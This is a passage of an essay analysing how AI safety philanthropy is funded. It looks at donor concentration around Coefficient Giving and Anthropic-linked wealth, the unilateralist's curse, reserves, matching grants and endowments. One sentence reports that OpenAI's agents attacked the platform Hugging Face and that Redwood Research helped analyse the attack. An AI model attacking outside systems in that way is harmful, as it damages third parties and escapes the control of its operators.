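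Older funders have a stake in AI companies as well. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested, as did Macroscopic Ventures, under an earlier name, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who pays for Schmidt Sciences. The funders that these investors support, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for about 79% of the money expected in 2026. That figure is an upper limit on exposure to AI companies, because Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt made their fortunes elsewhere and it isn't public how much each still holds in Anthropic. The lower limit is 14%, which counts only the OpenAI Foundation. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they did not name, in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally.

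The link between donors' wealth and the value of AI companies is arguably useful. If the companies become very valuable because AI is advancing quickly, safety work is probably more urgent, and the donors have more to spend on it. But AI shares could also fall because of a serious accident or a sudden government restriction, and the field would then get less money when it wanted more. Donors whose wealth is in one company may also favor research that helps the company over campaigns that would constrain it. Some people in the field already expect this of donors whose wealth is in Anthropic, though it is too early for any evidence from their grants.

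Donors with unconnected fortunes can still behave alike if they take the same advice. Coefficient Giving advises both Good Ventures and other donors on AI safety. Across all its causes, donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of its money in 2024 and about 20% in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the organisation's research had always been meant as "shared infrastructure" for any donors with a similar starting point. The more donors rely on it, the more money from separate fortunes depends on one group's judgement. Outsiders can't easily measure this, because Open Philanthropy's grants database generally left out grants it had recommended to other donors, according to its review of 2024.

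Staff numbers give a rough idea of who makes the judgements. The 2026 estimates list 109 people working on AI safety across the eleven funders. Coefficient Giving employs 70 of them, or 64%, which is more than its share of the money. Only some of these people assess grants. Another 2026 estimate was that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants, which would mean $30 million to $60 million per evaluator that year. If Anthropic's employees ask for help with their giving, they will probably ask the same few dozen people.

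When a donor leaves, relying on one adviser is less of a problem than relying on one fortune. If Good Ventures drops a subject, another of Coefficient Giving's donors can still fund it. But if the adviser makes a mistake, all of its donors could repeat it at once.

### The case for a dominant funder

A large funder can make commitments that small ones can't. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Alexander Berger, gave the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. Coefficient Giving helped it get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its AI safety grantees that year. When OpenAI's agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI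 brought in to analyse the attack. Berger said that this kind of infrastructure would not exist without philanthropy. His remark doesn't show that Redwood needed a single dominant donor, but a dozen small funders would have found it hard to agree on a grant that size.

A dominant funder also sees most of the proposals, so it can notice gaps and avoid funding the same work twice. Applicants go through fewer reviews.

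The most serious argument against having more funders is that harmful projects become more likely to get money. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In AI safety, the project could be research that speeds up the development of dangerous systems, or a political campaign that turns people against the field. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Berger wondered whether avoidable oversteps by safety advocates had contributed to that year's backlash against AI regulation. He thought the first version of a California bill had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and the backlash affected groups that had nothing to do with the bill.

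The same arithmetic works in favour of good projects. If each funder turns down half of the good ones, a single funder leaves half of them without money, while ten independent funders would leave out about one in a thousand if they could afford the rest. Whether more funders would help therefore depends on whether missed opportunities or harmful projects hurt the field more, and that probably differs by subject. A poor study of how language models work wastes money, while a clumsy campaign in a national legislature can do lasting damage. Funders can reduce the risk of backing harmful projects while staying independent by telling one another why they turned something down.

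### The case against a dominant funder

When one funder is much larger than the rest, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving acknowledged this in its October 2025 appeal for other donors, saying it had been slow to see that technical safety research was becoming more productive and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making some grants there without it. Its changes of method also have wide effects. According to the recruiting post, Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for applications so that its staff could spend more time identifying missing work and finding people to do it. That may have been a good decision, but applicants would have had more alternatives in a field with several funders of its size.

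Some work also needs a particular kind of funder. American private foundations such as Good Ventures can't give to political campaigns and face tight limits on paying for lobbying. Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups benefit from funders who fit their setting, such as visibly right-of-centre donors for a right-of-centre group or European donors for a European one. For such groups, even a large grant from the dominant funder can be a poor replacement for money from other donors. Coefficient Giving published this argument on 2 October 2025, one day after Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider more right-of-centre AI policy work. It still gave conservative groups as an example of grantees that might not suit Good Ventures.

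In the 2024 discussion of the withdrawals, Moskovitz wrote that having Good Ventures as the only large funder stood in the way of a wider group of donors and caused "a variety of second order problems". People blamed him even for things he chose not to fund. Since he had no formal control over Open Philanthropy, he thought his apparent power came from the lack of other donors.

He also said that FTX's money had not protected him, because outsiders had seen him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. A second large donor therefore did not help his reputation or, in the end, the field's finances. He seems to have wanted donors different enough from him that the public would hold them responsible for their own choices.

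### Reserves, longer grants and notice

Reserves are the most dependable protection because they work whatever the cause of the loss. But a reserve covering six months of spending at the 2025 level would cost the field about $277 million, which funders would have to pay once and then leave mostly unused. Funders often dislike this and may give less to a group that already has money in the bank. It would be cheaper to build reserves only in groups that get most of their income from one source, since they would run out of money first.

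Multi-year grants let people sign leases and accept jobs, but they depend on the funder being able and willing to pay. The Future Fund promised to fund Kettnaker's whole doctorate and paid none of it. Paying several years in advance would have got him the money but left it at risk, because everything the fund had paid out was open to a clawback. Advance payment makes more sense from an established foundation, which is more likely to change its mind than to go bankrupt.

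Advance notice helps only when a funder chooses to leave. One reader of Good Ventures' 2024 announcement compared it to a mass layoff, for which American law requires more notice than for a single dismissal because many people will be looking for similar work at once. By the same reasoning, a funder that leaves a whole subject should give its grantees more notice than a funder that ends one grant, since they will all apply to the same few replacements. The notice would be more useful if the funder also listed the subjects it was leaving, but Good Ventures did not publish such a list.

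### New donors and independent decisions

Matching grants have the best record of the remedies that bring in other money, as the Long-Term Future Fund's experience in 2023 showed, but a grantee that loses an outside donor can lose the matching money too. Limits on funding from one source create a similar risk. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single source. If a group sets a limit of half, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures, which works like an informal match. If the outside donor leaves, the group loses both dollars. The limit can also reduce the group's total funding, because a group that can raise only $300,000 elsewhere has to turn down anything above $300,000 from Good Ventures.

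Another suggestion from the 2024 discussion was to pay nonprofits to raise money. The commenter who proposed it said that a nonprofit typically gets a $200,000 grant for work that costs $200,000, while sales and marketing may make up 20% to 60% of a growing company's costs. He thought that perhaps 20% to 40% of Open Philanthropy's money should go towards finding other funding. At Coefficient Giving's 2025 level of spending, that would be at least $80 million for AI safety alone, more than Longview directed to the field that year. With that much money, dozens of groups would probably end up approaching the same few rich people. Paying for a smaller number of independent donor advisers looks more promising. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which works in one of the areas that Good Ventures left. He told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but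 that relationships with the advisers who help donors plan might matter more.

Independent regranting can remedy mistakes of judgement, but it doesn't protect against the loss of a funder, because it adds people who make decisions without adding sources of money. If Good Ventures funded ten regrantors, a grantee turned down by one could go to another, but all ten would lose their budgets if Good Ventures left. The Future Fund's regrantors lost theirs when FTX collapsed.

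An endowment, a large sum given outright to an independent organisation, would protect against both. At a real return of 5%, an organisation would need about $40 million to spend $2 million a year indefinitely, or about $25 million to do so for 20 years. The drawback for the field is that nobody could easily take the money back if the organisation did poor work. The drawback for the donor, which had put Moskovitz off, is that critics would still hold him responsible. Habryka replied that the recipients would still be independent, and Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if real plurality proved impossible.

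In October 2025, Coefficient Giving took the more direct route of appealing for other donors. It offered to help anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to AI safety, and said it could usually find them grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the least valuable ones Good Ventures would make. Coefficient Giving wanted more donors, and it published no calculation to support this claim. The informal match could explain much of the multiple, though. If a group's work is *v* times as valuable as Good Ventures' marginal grant, an outside dollar achieves *v* and also moves a Good Ventures dollar from work worth 1 to work worth *v*, for a total gain of 2*v* − 1. Grants only 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal one would then produce a multiple of 2 to 5.

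New money has come in since 2024. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving had more than doubled the funding it directed from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. The appeal can't explain much of that increase, because nine months of the year had passed before the appeal was published. The increase covers all of Coefficient Giving's causes, and there is no published figure for AI safety. Good Ventures was also eager to give faster, so its share could stay high even as others joined. Berger said in July 2026 that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming wave of philanthropy. He told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that he had basically no idea how much of the new donors' money would come through it.
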